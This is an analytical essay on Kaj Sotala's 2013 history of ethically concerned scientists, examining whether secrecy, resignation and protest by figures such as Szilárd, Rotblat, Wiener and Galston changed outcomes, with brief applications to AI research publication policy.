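# Kaj Sotala's "A brief history of ethically concerned scientists" and its lessons for AI researchers

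## What does the essay say, and why was it written?

*A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* (2013) is an essay by Kaj Sotala about thirteen scientists and inventors who worried about the harm science could do, and how they responded. It was published on LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), on 9 February 2013, according to the site's topic page *Information Hazards*. Sotala was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI and also maintained LessWrong. MIRI had changed its name from the Singularity Institute only days before, which is why one of the essay's critics still uses the old name.

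Above his source list, Sotala credits Vincent Fagot with the historical research. The sources are published books and articles, many of them from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so the essay is best read as a compilation. In *March Newsletter*, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (2013), gave two reasons for publishing it: to celebrate scientists who took the social consequences of their work seriously, and to make it easier for others to write about scientists' social responsibility. Later that year, MIRI (2013) listed the essay among its accomplishments in a fundraising post, under "other substantial articles" and apart from its research papers, but didn't describe its contents or purpose. Neither the post nor the newsletter mentions Fagot.

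Sotala's essay opens with a short argument, and almost all of the rest is biography. He writes that most people think scientists are not responsible for how others use their discoveries. This attitude is tempting because it lets researchers concentrate on their work and leave the consequences to others. But technology becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, so the attitude may not be worth encouraging.

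### Thirteen people and four kinds of response

The biographies fall into five groups: pre-industrial inventors, chemical warfare, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), and "informatics", meaning computing and AI.

The first group in the essay kept dangerous knowledge secret. Sotala starts with the alchemists, who in F. S. Taylor's account hid their methods because wicked men would probably abuse them. Leonardo da Vinci served as a military engineer, yet he called war a most bestial madness and valued good defences mainly because they protected people from tyrants. He refused to publish his plans for submarines because of "the evil nature of men", who he wrote would use them to sink ships with the crews aboard. John Napier, the inventor of logarithms, experimented with a new form of artillery, saw how destructive it was and kept the details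 to himself. Robert Boyle, a pioneer of physics and chemistry, wanted his science to improve farming and medicine. He also learned a good deal about poisons, explosives, invisible ink and counterfeit money, and he hid that knowledge "even from my nearest Friends". Sotala quotes Leonardo and Boyle on their own motives, but not Napier.

Sotala's preface names three ways that worried researchers responded: hiding their work, moving to other fields, and campaigning to change how others used it. Nobody in the essay after 1900 responded only by keeping quiet. Refusing to take part in a project can be grouped with moving to another field, since the researcher turns away from the work in both cases. The biologists need a fourth category because they tried to agree on rules for their whole field.

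| Person | Worry | Response | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leonardo da Vinci (1452–1519) | Submarines as weapons | Kept his plans unpublished | Withholding |
| John Napier (1550–1617) | A new form of artillery | Kept the details secret; spoke against new weapons on his deathbed | Withholding |
| Robert Boyle (1627–1691) | Poisons, explosives, counterfeiting | Concealed what he knew | Withholding |
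| Clara Immerwahr (1870–1915) | Her husband Fritz Haber's work on poison gas | Tried repeatedly to dissuade him | Campaigning |
| Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) | Military use of his meteorology to spread gas | Destroyed unpublished work; turned to studying the causes of war | Refusing or changing field; withholding |
| Arthur Galston (1920–2008) | Agent Orange, a herbicide that grew out of his botany | Fought to end the spraying in Vietnam | Campaigning |
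| Leó Szilárd (1898–1964) | A German atomic bomb, then the American one | Had his chain-reaction patent kept secret; petitioned; moved to biology | Withholding; campaigning; refusing or changing field |
| Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) | An atomic bomb with no German bomb to deter | Left the Manhattan Project; worked for arms control | Refusing or changing field; campaigning |
| Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) | Military use of his research; automation | Refused requests from the arms industry and General Electric; published warnings | Refusing or changing field; withholding; campaigning |
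| Paul Berg (born 1926) | Bacteria carrying genes from a virus that infects humans | Halted his experiment; called for a moratorium, a temporary stop to such work | Refusing or changing field; agreeing on rules |
| Robert Pollack | The same experiment | Helped persuade Berg to halt it | Campaigning |
| Maxine Singer (born 1931) | Hazards of recombinant DNA | Co-wrote a letter asking for a study committee; helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on safety guidelines | Agreeing on rules |
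| Bill Joy (born 1954) | AI, genetic engineering, nanotechnology | Called for limits; later invested in green technology | Campaigning; refusing or changing field |

A few people don't fit the scheme well. Immerwahr and Pollack each tried to persuade one colleague in private, which is campaigning on a small scale, and Berg stopped his own experiment well before anyone had agreed on rules.

The order of the groups also implies an argument that Sotala only partly states. Napier could see that a gun was a weapon, while Galston was a botanist whose work other people later turned into one. Sotala says recombinant DNA research could itself be dangerous, because a peaceful experiment might accidentally create an infectious disease, and an epidemic can spread much further than a bomb's blast. At each step the researcher has less warning. AI comes last because Sotala thinks it might be the extreme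 case, a technology that seems harmless at first but ends up able to do great damage.

### Wiener and Joy on machines

Sotala writes that, in the worst case, AI systems capable of rapidly improving themselves could drive humanity extinct. He gives this claim one sentence and does not argue for it. The substance of the AI part comes from two people who had given warnings earlier.

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1960 *Science* published his paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". Sotala picks out two warnings from it. The first is that a machine may act so fast, and so irrevocably, that people lack the information to step in before it has finished. The second is that a machine, like the genies in stories, could fulfil the letter of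 a request but not its spirit.

The two problems Wiener warned about are much worse together than apart. The owner of a slow machine that follows instructions literally can watch it go wrong, stop it and rephrase the request, and a fast machine with exactly the right goal doesn't need to be stopped. But a machine that is both fast and literal gives its owner no chance to correct it, so Wiener concluded that people must make certain beforehand that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire" and not something that only resembles it. This danger exists even without malice or a military customer, whereas Wiener's better-known refusals to help weapons makers came from worry about the people who would receive his work.

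Joy came to the subject from the computer industry, where he had played a major part in developing the BSD Unix operating system and had co-founded Sun Microsystems. In 1998 he met the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil at a conference, and Kurzweil gave him a preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Its discussion of the risks of AI disturbed Joy, and *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, disturbed him further. He began to wonder whether his whole career had been helping to create a world in which machines replace people.

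The result was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* magazine published in 2000. Joy wrote about the dangers of AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and called for limits on developing the technologies he thought too dangerous. In the passage Sotala quotes, Joy doubts that people who "downloaded" themselves into machines would still be human in any sense we understand, and fears that humanity might be lost that way even if all the equipment worked. One LessWrong commenter found this presumptuous because it assumes that all humans want to remain human. That objection applies much less to Wiener's warning, which assumes only that people want machines to do what they meant.

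Joy followed the article with a 2005 *New York Times* piece, written with Kurzweil, arguing that it had been a mistake to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus on the internet. He also tried to write a book, but decided he could achieve more through investment and joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins that same year.

These two cases are weaker precedents for AI researchers than the weapons cases. Both men warned the public, and Joy asked for limits, but the essay doesn't describe anyone who stopped building an AI system because it alarmed them.

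### The argument over secrecy

Many of the first readers took the essay for a defence of scientific secrecy, and the original opening gave them some reason to. In it, Sotala described the prevailing attitude as being that researchers should spread all their results "as widely as possible" and that they bear no responsibility for what people do with them. He then said that this was not necessarily the attitude to encourage, which, read straightforwardly, casts doubt on openness as much as on irresponsibility.

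Sotala called this a common misunderstanding and made two changes. He cut the phrase about sharing research. He also added a paragraph stating that he was not arguing for any specific approach, and that readers should decide for themselves which approaches had succeeded and which were worth copying. He must have made the cut within a month, because Muehlhauser repeated the opening in the newsletter of 7 March without the phrase. (Another revision had nothing to do with secrecy. A reader found the account of Berg's experiment vague and spooky, and Sotala adopted the reader's wording, explaining that his sources had disagreed about the date.)

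Some of what had misled readers remained after the new paragraph was added. One commenter called the essay a recitation of arguments and anecdotes in favour of secrecy, and said that a neutral author would have included some against it. The criticism has some merit, since six of the thirteen people withheld or destroyed work, and Sotala profiles nobody who worried about a discovery and published it because openness seemed safer. LessWrong still files the essay under *Information Hazards*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. But only the three pre-industrial inventors rely mainly on silence, and Sotala quotes at length from Galston, who had concluded that avoiding harmful projects was not enough and that a scientist should stay involved with a discovery to the end.

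The sharpest attack came from a pseudonymous commenter, V_V, who argued that if one scientist conceals a discovery, somebody else will soon repeat it, and that if scrupulous researchers all leave a field, only the unscrupulous remain. V_V added that secret work leaks and is more likely to go wrong without public oversight. V_V also guessed that Sotala's employer was using the idea of secret, dangerous knowledge to excuse its "conspicuous lack of published research". In V_V's view, an organisation that really cared about AI safety would publish as much as possible, above all to the people who might be building AI, because it was very unlikely to build the first general-purpose AI itself or to get it right in secret.

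Sotala responded to this reading of his essay but did not address the accusation about MIRI. He wrote that the criticism would be fairer if he had described only scientists who hid their research. Others in the essay had studied the causes of war, campaigned against a particular weapon or helped to draft voluntary guidelines, and he said its message was general responsibility. He then explained what this meant for AI, more plainly than he does anywhere in the essay. He said researchers should consider the consequences of their work and do what they think will best prevent a bad outcome. That could mean keeping some things secret, concentrating on the AI architectures that seem safest, seeking reasonable regulation, or telling other scientists about particular risks that their research has uncovered. He thought it was still an open question whether to publish a given result, and that secrecy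 was worth considering "sometimes, maybe".

V_V's criticism of MIRI's research record had some basis, though it soon became outdated. In *Greetings from the Executive Director*, published in July, Muehlhauser (2013) listed six research papers that MIRI had released since the start of the year and described a shift early in 2013 from building a movement to doing research. This suggests that research had not been MIRI's main activity before then. V_V's claim about Sotala's motive is a guess. MIRI's stated reasons for publishing the essay don't support it, although they would be unlikely to even if it were true.

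V_V replied with a better objection, asking who was claiming that scientists shouldn't take ethics into account, if that was all Sotala wanted them to do. Sotala cites no one who holds the attitude he describes in his opening. The two closest examples he gives were both more than fifty years old by 2013. One is a remark by Taylor, which O. T. Benfey quoted in 1956, that scientists of the day did not always acknowledge the moral responsibility the alchemists had felt. The other is a letter in which Wiener describes the custom of giving scientific information to anyone who seriously asks for it.

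The essay doesn't go nearly as far as the advice in Sotala's reply. In its two-sentence conclusion, Sotala writes that technology's destructive potential will keep growing while many norms of science still assume that researchers need not worry much about how others use their results. He hopes that his examples will encourage more researchers to consider the consequences.

Sotala dealt with policy in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), a survey he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. It covers more than 250 references and sorts proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, into three classes: measures that society could take, external constraints on what an AGI can do, and designs that would make an AGI safe from the inside. Restricting research belongs to the first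 class. According to the survey, Berglas, one of the writers whose ideas it covers, later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict computer hardware or otherwise prevent the creation of AGI. The third class corresponds to the "safest architectures" in Sotala's reply to V_V and has almost no precedent in the essay. Apart from the biologists with their guidelines, none of the thirteen tried to make the dangerous technology itself safer.

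## Did keeping research secret prevent its use?

Of the thirteen people in the essay, Leó Szilárd offers the best test of withholding, meaning a decision not to publish or share a result because others might misuse it. Leonardo, Napier and Boyle kept their secrets alone, and nobody knows how much difference it made. Szilárd tried for years to keep the chain reaction out of German hands, he asked physicists in four countries to help, and many of the letters and telegrams survive. (In a chain reaction, neutrons from one split nucleus split further nuclei, which releases energy in a reactor or a bomb.)

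### The patent

Szilárd filed his patent on the chain reaction in 1934, while living in London as a refugee from Germany. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the British War Office refused his request to keep it secret, but the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936.

It is less clear what Szilárd wanted from the secret patent. In *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, Sotala writes that Szilárd feared Nazi scientists would find the patent and build weapons from it. But in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said that a secret military patent forced British officials to look closely at the idea, and that Szilárd hoped they would fund experiments. In his view, Szilárd never thought a patent would stop the Germans.

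Szilárd could have had both motives. His letter to the Admiralty described bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones and warned that foreign powers might use them. Grace left the question open in her later report for MIRI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

Szilárd's patent contained little to hide or to fund. In 1934 nobody knew of a reaction in which one neutron releases more than one, and he patented what would follow if such a reaction existed. He imagined a neutron making an atom radioactive so that it gave off another neutron or two, and did not imagine a nucleus breaking in half. On 21 December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. He reversed the request a month later, after learning that chemists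 in Berlin had split uranium. A German physicist who read the patent in 1936 would have learned only that an unknown reaction would be important if it existed.

One LessWrong commenter, citing a biography of Szilárd, argued that his secrecy made it hard to find collaborators between 1934 and 1940 and so slowed down everyone, not only the Germans. This seems doubtful for the early years, since Szilárd did tell leading British physicists about his idea. They thought it was unworkable, and in the form he then proposed, it was. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he had not started the search in Britain, because the results might have given Germany the bomb first. If Wellerstein is right about the motive for the patent, Szilárd had hoped it would help him start that search, and it failed to.

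### The campaign of 1939

The essay omits Szilárd's secrecy campaign, which took place between the patent and the Einstein–Szilárd letter. Wellerstein considers the campaign Szilárd's most important contribution. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed it from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

In January 1939 Szilárd heard about fission, the splitting of nuclei, and realised that his chain reaction would work if each split nucleus released enough neutrons. At Columbia University in New York he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, to keep the subject quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilárd recalled that both he and Fermi wanted to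 be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was likely to think of the same experiment. He explained that fission might make extremely dangerous bombs possible and that physicists might have to stop publishing about it. But he didn't ask Joliot to do anything, and only promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on a policy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, waited some weeks, assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea, and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

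The Columbia physicists had meanwhile found the same neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay.

Then the French note appeared in *Nature*, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilárd disagreed, because the French had shown that fission releases neutrons but not how many, and a chain reaction depends on the number. He also thought that if the Americans kept silent, Joliot would have to do the same, because they could read his results while he couldn't read theirs. Fermi and Szilárd left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

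While Pegram hesitated, Szilárd and his friends tried to build an agreement for him to approve. Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris on 31 March. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that a fission bomb was feasible or that secrecy would work, but he drafted instructions for his institute in Copenhagen anyway. A rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was helping.

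Joliot's team turned the plan down for several reasons, according to Weart. Joliot believed in open, international science. He and his colleagues expected power stations long before bombs, and they needed published discoveries to raise money for that work. They didn't believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They also thought that manuscripts passing between four countries would reach Germany even if every laboratory complied. And they believed the secret was already out, because an American news agency had reported in February that a Washington group had seen neutrons from fission. The reporter was mistaken, as the group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

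On 7 April they sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the journal printed it on 22 April. George Thomson then warned the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Pegram had already decided that secrecy was hopeless.

Weart thinks the scheme came "within an inch of success", which slightly overstates it. The German letters were direct reactions to the French paper, so Joliot's agreement would probably have delayed them. But two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Lev Rusinov, reached a similar neutron count only days after the French, and nobody had asked them to join the pact.

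### The silence of 1940

According to MIRI's summary of Grace's report, the secrecy effort "largely ended" with Joliot's refusal, but Weart's history shows that it resumed and was much more successful. Szilárd started with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a reactor could probably be made to work, and asked the editor not to print it. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which determined whether graphite could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd proposed keeping the figure secret, but this time Pegram sided with Szilárd. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and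 Szilárd persuaded him to delay publication.

The American government wasn't involved in the censorship. When Szilárd raised the issue with the official uranium committee in April, the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. Szilárd also asked for a fund to compensate young physicists for withholding papers, which was a real sacrifice for them.

An oversight settled the matter in June, when the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson. They had made neptunium, the element one step before plutonium, and hadn't seen what it meant for fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send fission papers to his committee before publication. Within weeks he controlled all American publication on fission.

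Breit succeeded where Szilárd had failed partly because he offered scientists better terms. He promised to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit, and he wrote as a committee chairman of the National Research Council. The other reason was the war. France was collapsing, and scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission months earlier. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before.

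### Did it slow Germany down?

Weart's strongest claim is that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi and Anderson had published their figure for how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The Germans rejected graphite and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of.

Later research makes this much less likely. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reanalysed the wartime measurements from both sides. A material's cross section, given here in millibarns (mb), measures how readily it absorbs neutrons, and a moderator needs a low one. Fermi and Anderson's secret value for carbon was 3.0 mb. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value on theoretical grounds in 1939, so the Germans had the right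 number before the Americans kept it secret.

German physicists stopped believing that graphite would work in a reactor in January 1941, when Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the best German graphite. They calculated that its carbon had a neutron absorption of 7.5 mb, close to the maximum for a working reactor, which was 7.8 mb by another German's calculation. Bothe had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, as Fermi had, and he didn't know that the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. A published American figure would have exposed the problem sooner. But Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months, and when the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

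Evidence from Park and colleagues suggests that judgement was reasonable. The German graphite had about twice as much boron as the worst American graphite that Fermi considered, and nearly five times as much as the grade produced for the first reactor. The Americans made their purer graphite using exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and hotter furnaces, with the help of a top wartime priority rating. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but the Americans wanted 250 tons.

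The effect of keeping the plutonium result secret is harder to judge. The result would have been of little direct use to a country without a working reactor. But the German army gave up the project in 1942 because no application seemed near, and a clear way to make a bomb might have persuaded it to continue.

According to MIRI's summary, Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation" but may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems right, but secrecy was still a sensible precaution in 1940, when nobody in New York knew about the German coke shortage and the danger looked greater than it turned out to be.

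Secrecy also had drawbacks, including its effect on Soviet physicists. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on precedents for governing AI, relates that Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed how few fission papers the *Physical Review* was printing, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a serious possibility, and pressed Moscow harder. Kurchatov had already told his government about the military uses of fission in 1939, so the missing papers didn't give him the idea. But Flyorov noticed them too, and Stalin approved a bomb project after Flyorov's letters of April 1942.

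The other drawback was that secrecy outlasted the emergency. Wellerstein told Grace that the physicists' self-censorship turned into civilian and then military secrecy between 1939 and 1943. Even the military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. Instead, the Atomic Energy Act made whole categories of nuclear knowledge secret by default. According to Issues in Science and Technology, officials used classification to silence critics, and the Soviet Union still got its bomb, with the help of spies.

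### Rediscovery, warnings and missing records

V_V's objection that somebody else will soon repeat a concealed discovery came up several times in the comments on *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*. One reader cited Jared Diamond's view that discoveries arrive when conditions are right, give or take a few decades, no matter who makes them. Another replied that even a few years can matter a lot in a war, and that the United States probably wouldn't have sprayed Agent Orange in Vietnam if Galston's results had come a decade or two later. The same commenter noted that delay doesn't always help, since the superpowers might have been more willing to use the atomic bomb on each other if it had arrived in the 1950s, with no Hiroshima as an example.

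The commenter also objected that secrecy hides warnings. If chemists had kept the toxicity of dimethylmercury secret, laboratories would keep poisoning people with it. This is convincing for accidents, where the people at risk are the ones who need to know. It is less convincing for weapons, because a warning can reveal most of what is needed to build one. In early 1939 one could hardly explain why fission neutrons were dangerous without explaining how to use them. Szilárd's answer was to circulate results among friendly laboratories, so that they would still be warned, but this depends on nobody leaking the results.

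Commenters also pointed out that history undercounts successful secrets. We would know if Napier had built a better cannon, but not how long he delayed artillery by keeping quiet. One commenter argued that no history of successful concealment can exist, which is too strong, because some secrets come out later. The US National Security Agency probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers, years before it appeared in the open literature, and this eventually became known. Group efforts like Breit's also leave letters behind. The gap in the record mostly concerns people who worked alone, and it gives no reason to assume that they usually succeeded.

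The most useful contribution was one commenter's rule of thumb for dangerous results. If many people work in the field, the commenter suggested, it is better to reveal at least part of the result and start a discussion of the risks. If few people do, someone else is less likely to rediscover the result, and secrecy makes more sense.

In a simple model, each rival group would find the hidden result independently, at a constant, purely illustrative rate of 0.05 a year. The expected delay is then 20 years divided by the number of rival groups.

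| Rival groups | Combined rate per year | Expected delay | Chance of rediscovery within two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 years | 10% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 years | 39% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 year | 86% |

Real rates of discovery aren't constant. Before 1938 hardly anybody was looking for a chain reaction, but after the discovery of fission two teams found the crucial neutrons within weeks of each other. Beliefs about the number of rivals also matter. The French underestimated the value of staying silent because they thought physicists everywhere were racing to do their experiment. According to Weart, only the Columbia group was, and that group was asking for a truce.

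### Withholding in AI

In November 2018, five years after the essay was published, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new research would be private by default. He worried that results about how to make AI safe might also help people build it faster, and he wanted researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea was fit to share. The policy was defensible by the commenter's rule, since very few people worked on such questions. In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. We can't conclude much about secrecy from this, because outsiders can't check whether the unpublished ideas were dangerous or whether outside criticism would have improved them.

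OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a program that generates text, is easier to assess. In February 2019 the company published a paper about the model and released a small version, but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. By August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and released a copy. Anyone with enough computing power could have done the same, because OpenAI had made its method public. OpenAI released the original in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

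Holding back a model for a limited time can still be worthwhile if somebody uses the delay to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. This plan can work even if others develop such tools independently, as long as the repairs are made first.

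When the secret is an idea rather than a model, AI may itself shorten the delay that secrecy causes. Weart notes that only a few laboratories could have done the 1939 neutron experiment, because it required ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. If AI systems come to do much of the work of research, a rival may need little more than a capable system and a reason to use it on the problem.

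Rediscovery can be quick even with only one rival. In the model above, if that rival's AI would find a given result at an illustrative rate of twelve times a year, the expected delay is one month. But that rate assumes the rival is working on the problem. A dangerous result that nobody else is looking for could stay hidden for much longer.

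## Did scientists who refused, resigned or protested change the outcome?

Most of the people Sotala describes in *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* did more than keep secrets. Their refusals and protests often made little difference compared with what would have happened without them, and several of the stories need correcting before anyone can judge what the actions achieved.

### Refusing to take part

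Clara Immerwahr's case is the least certain. Sotala writes that she took her own life in 1915, after her pleas to her husband, Fritz Haber, had failed and he had overseen the first major chlorine attack. Many people have since read her death as a protest, but Friedrich and Hoffmann (2017), in *Clara Immerwahr*, found little evidence for this. No farewell letter is known, and most of the testimony is conflicting and dates from forty years later. The physicist James Franck thought that Haber's gas work had surely played a part, while a relative by marriage dismissed the stories of her pleading with Haber as nonsense. In letters written within days of her death, two acquaintances blamed an unhappy marriage. She may still have objected to the gas, as an officer who met her at a proving ground remembered. Haber continued his work after her death, whether or not it was a protest.

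Sotala dates Lewis Fry Richardson's break with meteorology to the Second World War, which is at least ten years too late. Richardson, a Quaker, left Britain's Meteorological Office in 1916 to join an ambulance unit in France. He returned in 1919 but, according to MacTutor's *Lewis Fry Richardson*, resigned in 1920 because the Office had become part of the Air Ministry. He studied turbulence in his spare time during the 1920s, and Nautilus' *Cloudy With a Chance of War* (2014) dates his move from studying weather to studying war to around the end of that decade. The story that he destroyed unpublished work because poison-gas experts were interested in it comes from his wife and is set between the wars. He didn't abandon the subject entirely, and co-wrote a paper on turbulence in water in 1948.

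Universities wouldn't employ Richardson after the First World War because he had been a conscientious objector, and when one offered him a chair in meteorology in 1940, he turned it down to study war. But he didn't deprive the military of much. He had published his method of calculating the weather in 1922, and it became the basis of modern forecasting, which armed forces also use. His statistical work on wars founded a field but didn't explain much about why wars happen. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport, whom MacTutor quotes, thought the main new finding was that neither armaments nor collective security seemed to prevent wars.

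Norbert Wiener admitted that his refusal to share a paper would have little practical effect. After the Second World War, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of an earlier paper. Wiener refused and sent his answer to the *Atlantic Monthly*, which published it in January 1947. In the passage Sotala quotes, Wiener writes that he can "only protest pro forma", since the researcher could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. He had written it for the government during the war. If it was his 1942 report on prediction, as seems likely, anyone could buy it as a book from 1949. Wiener was still pleased to have the chance to raise the moral question in public.

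In 1949 General Electric asked Wiener to advise its managers on automation and teach its engineers. He refused because he expected automation to put people out of work. The company had plenty of other engineers, and there is no sign that his refusal slowed it down. Sotala doesn't mention that Wiener also wrote that year to Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, to warn him about automation and offer help. Reuther was interested, but factories automated anyway. Wiener's difficulty in both cases was that he had already published or taught most of what people wanted from him.

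### Rotblat, Pugwash and Agent Orange

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had no bomb programme to deter. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had already shocked him by remarking that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Sotala covers this but doesn't explain why the resignation had so little effect. The former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg writes in *The Doomsday Machine* that Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned on learning that Germany had no bomb programme, and that officials threatened to deport him if he told colleagues why he was leaving (quoted in Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, 2022). The project lost one physicist, whose colleagues didn't hear his reasons, and tested a bomb about seven months later.

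Rotblat's later campaigning had a better chance of making a difference. In 1955 he was one of eleven scientists and intellectuals who signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which warned governments that nuclear war could end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Sotala writes that the conferences helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

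The evidence is mixed for the test ban. In 1962 Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground tests with fewer foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. Pugwash had therefore influenced the negotiations, but the two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections they still needed, and their treaty didn't cover underground tests. The missile crisis of October 1962 and public alarm about fallout probably did more to bring about the treaty.

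The evidence that scientists changed the outcome is stronger for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. At Pugwash and similar meetings, Soviet scientists heard the American argument that such defences speed up an arms race, years before their government accepted it. Belfield points to another channel, a joint Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. Many of its members went into government and later contributed to the 1972 agreements. Nobody can say how much of the result was due to scientists who talked across the Iron Curtain and how much to those who took official jobs.

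Arthur Galston's campaign against Agent Orange had a clearer result, although he contributed less to the herbicide than Sotala suggests. As a graduate student during the Second World War, Galston found that a compound called TIBA made soybeans flower earlier, and that too much of it made their leaves fall off. Military researchers later took an interest in this effect, and his work may have encouraged the army to consider defoliation, for which he felt responsible. But Agent Orange was a mixture of two different compounds, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T, which other scientists had developed as weedkillers.

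Aircraft began spraying herbicides over Vietnam in 1962. Galston and other plant scientists started protesting to President Johnson in 1966, without success. A study for the National Cancer Institute later found that 2,4,5-T, an ingredient of Agent Orange, caused birth defects in laboratory animals. Galston and the biologist Matthew Meselson raised the danger with Nixon's science adviser, and the Defense Department suspended the use of Agent Orange in April 1970, though aircraft kept spraying other herbicides until early 1971. Sotala's claim that Galston and others convinced Nixon to end the spraying is close to the truth, but they needed the toxicologists' results to do it.

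Galston also asked for much less than Rotblat. An American president could give up one herbicide without a treaty and without worrying that the Soviet Union would keep using it.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Unlike refusing to work for a government, warning it can speed up the technology that worries the scientist. In a letter he prepared with Leó Szilárd in the summer of 1939, Einstein told President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped the sale of uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the economist Alexander Sachs waited until 11 October, when he could read the letter to Roosevelt in person. Roosevelt replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and soon set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium.

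Sotala credits the letter with helping to start the Manhattan Project, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the letter "vital". Wellerstein disagreed when Grace interviewed him. The uranium committee paid only for experiments to find out whether reactors or bombs could be built in time for the war. By 1941 the Americans had concluded that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

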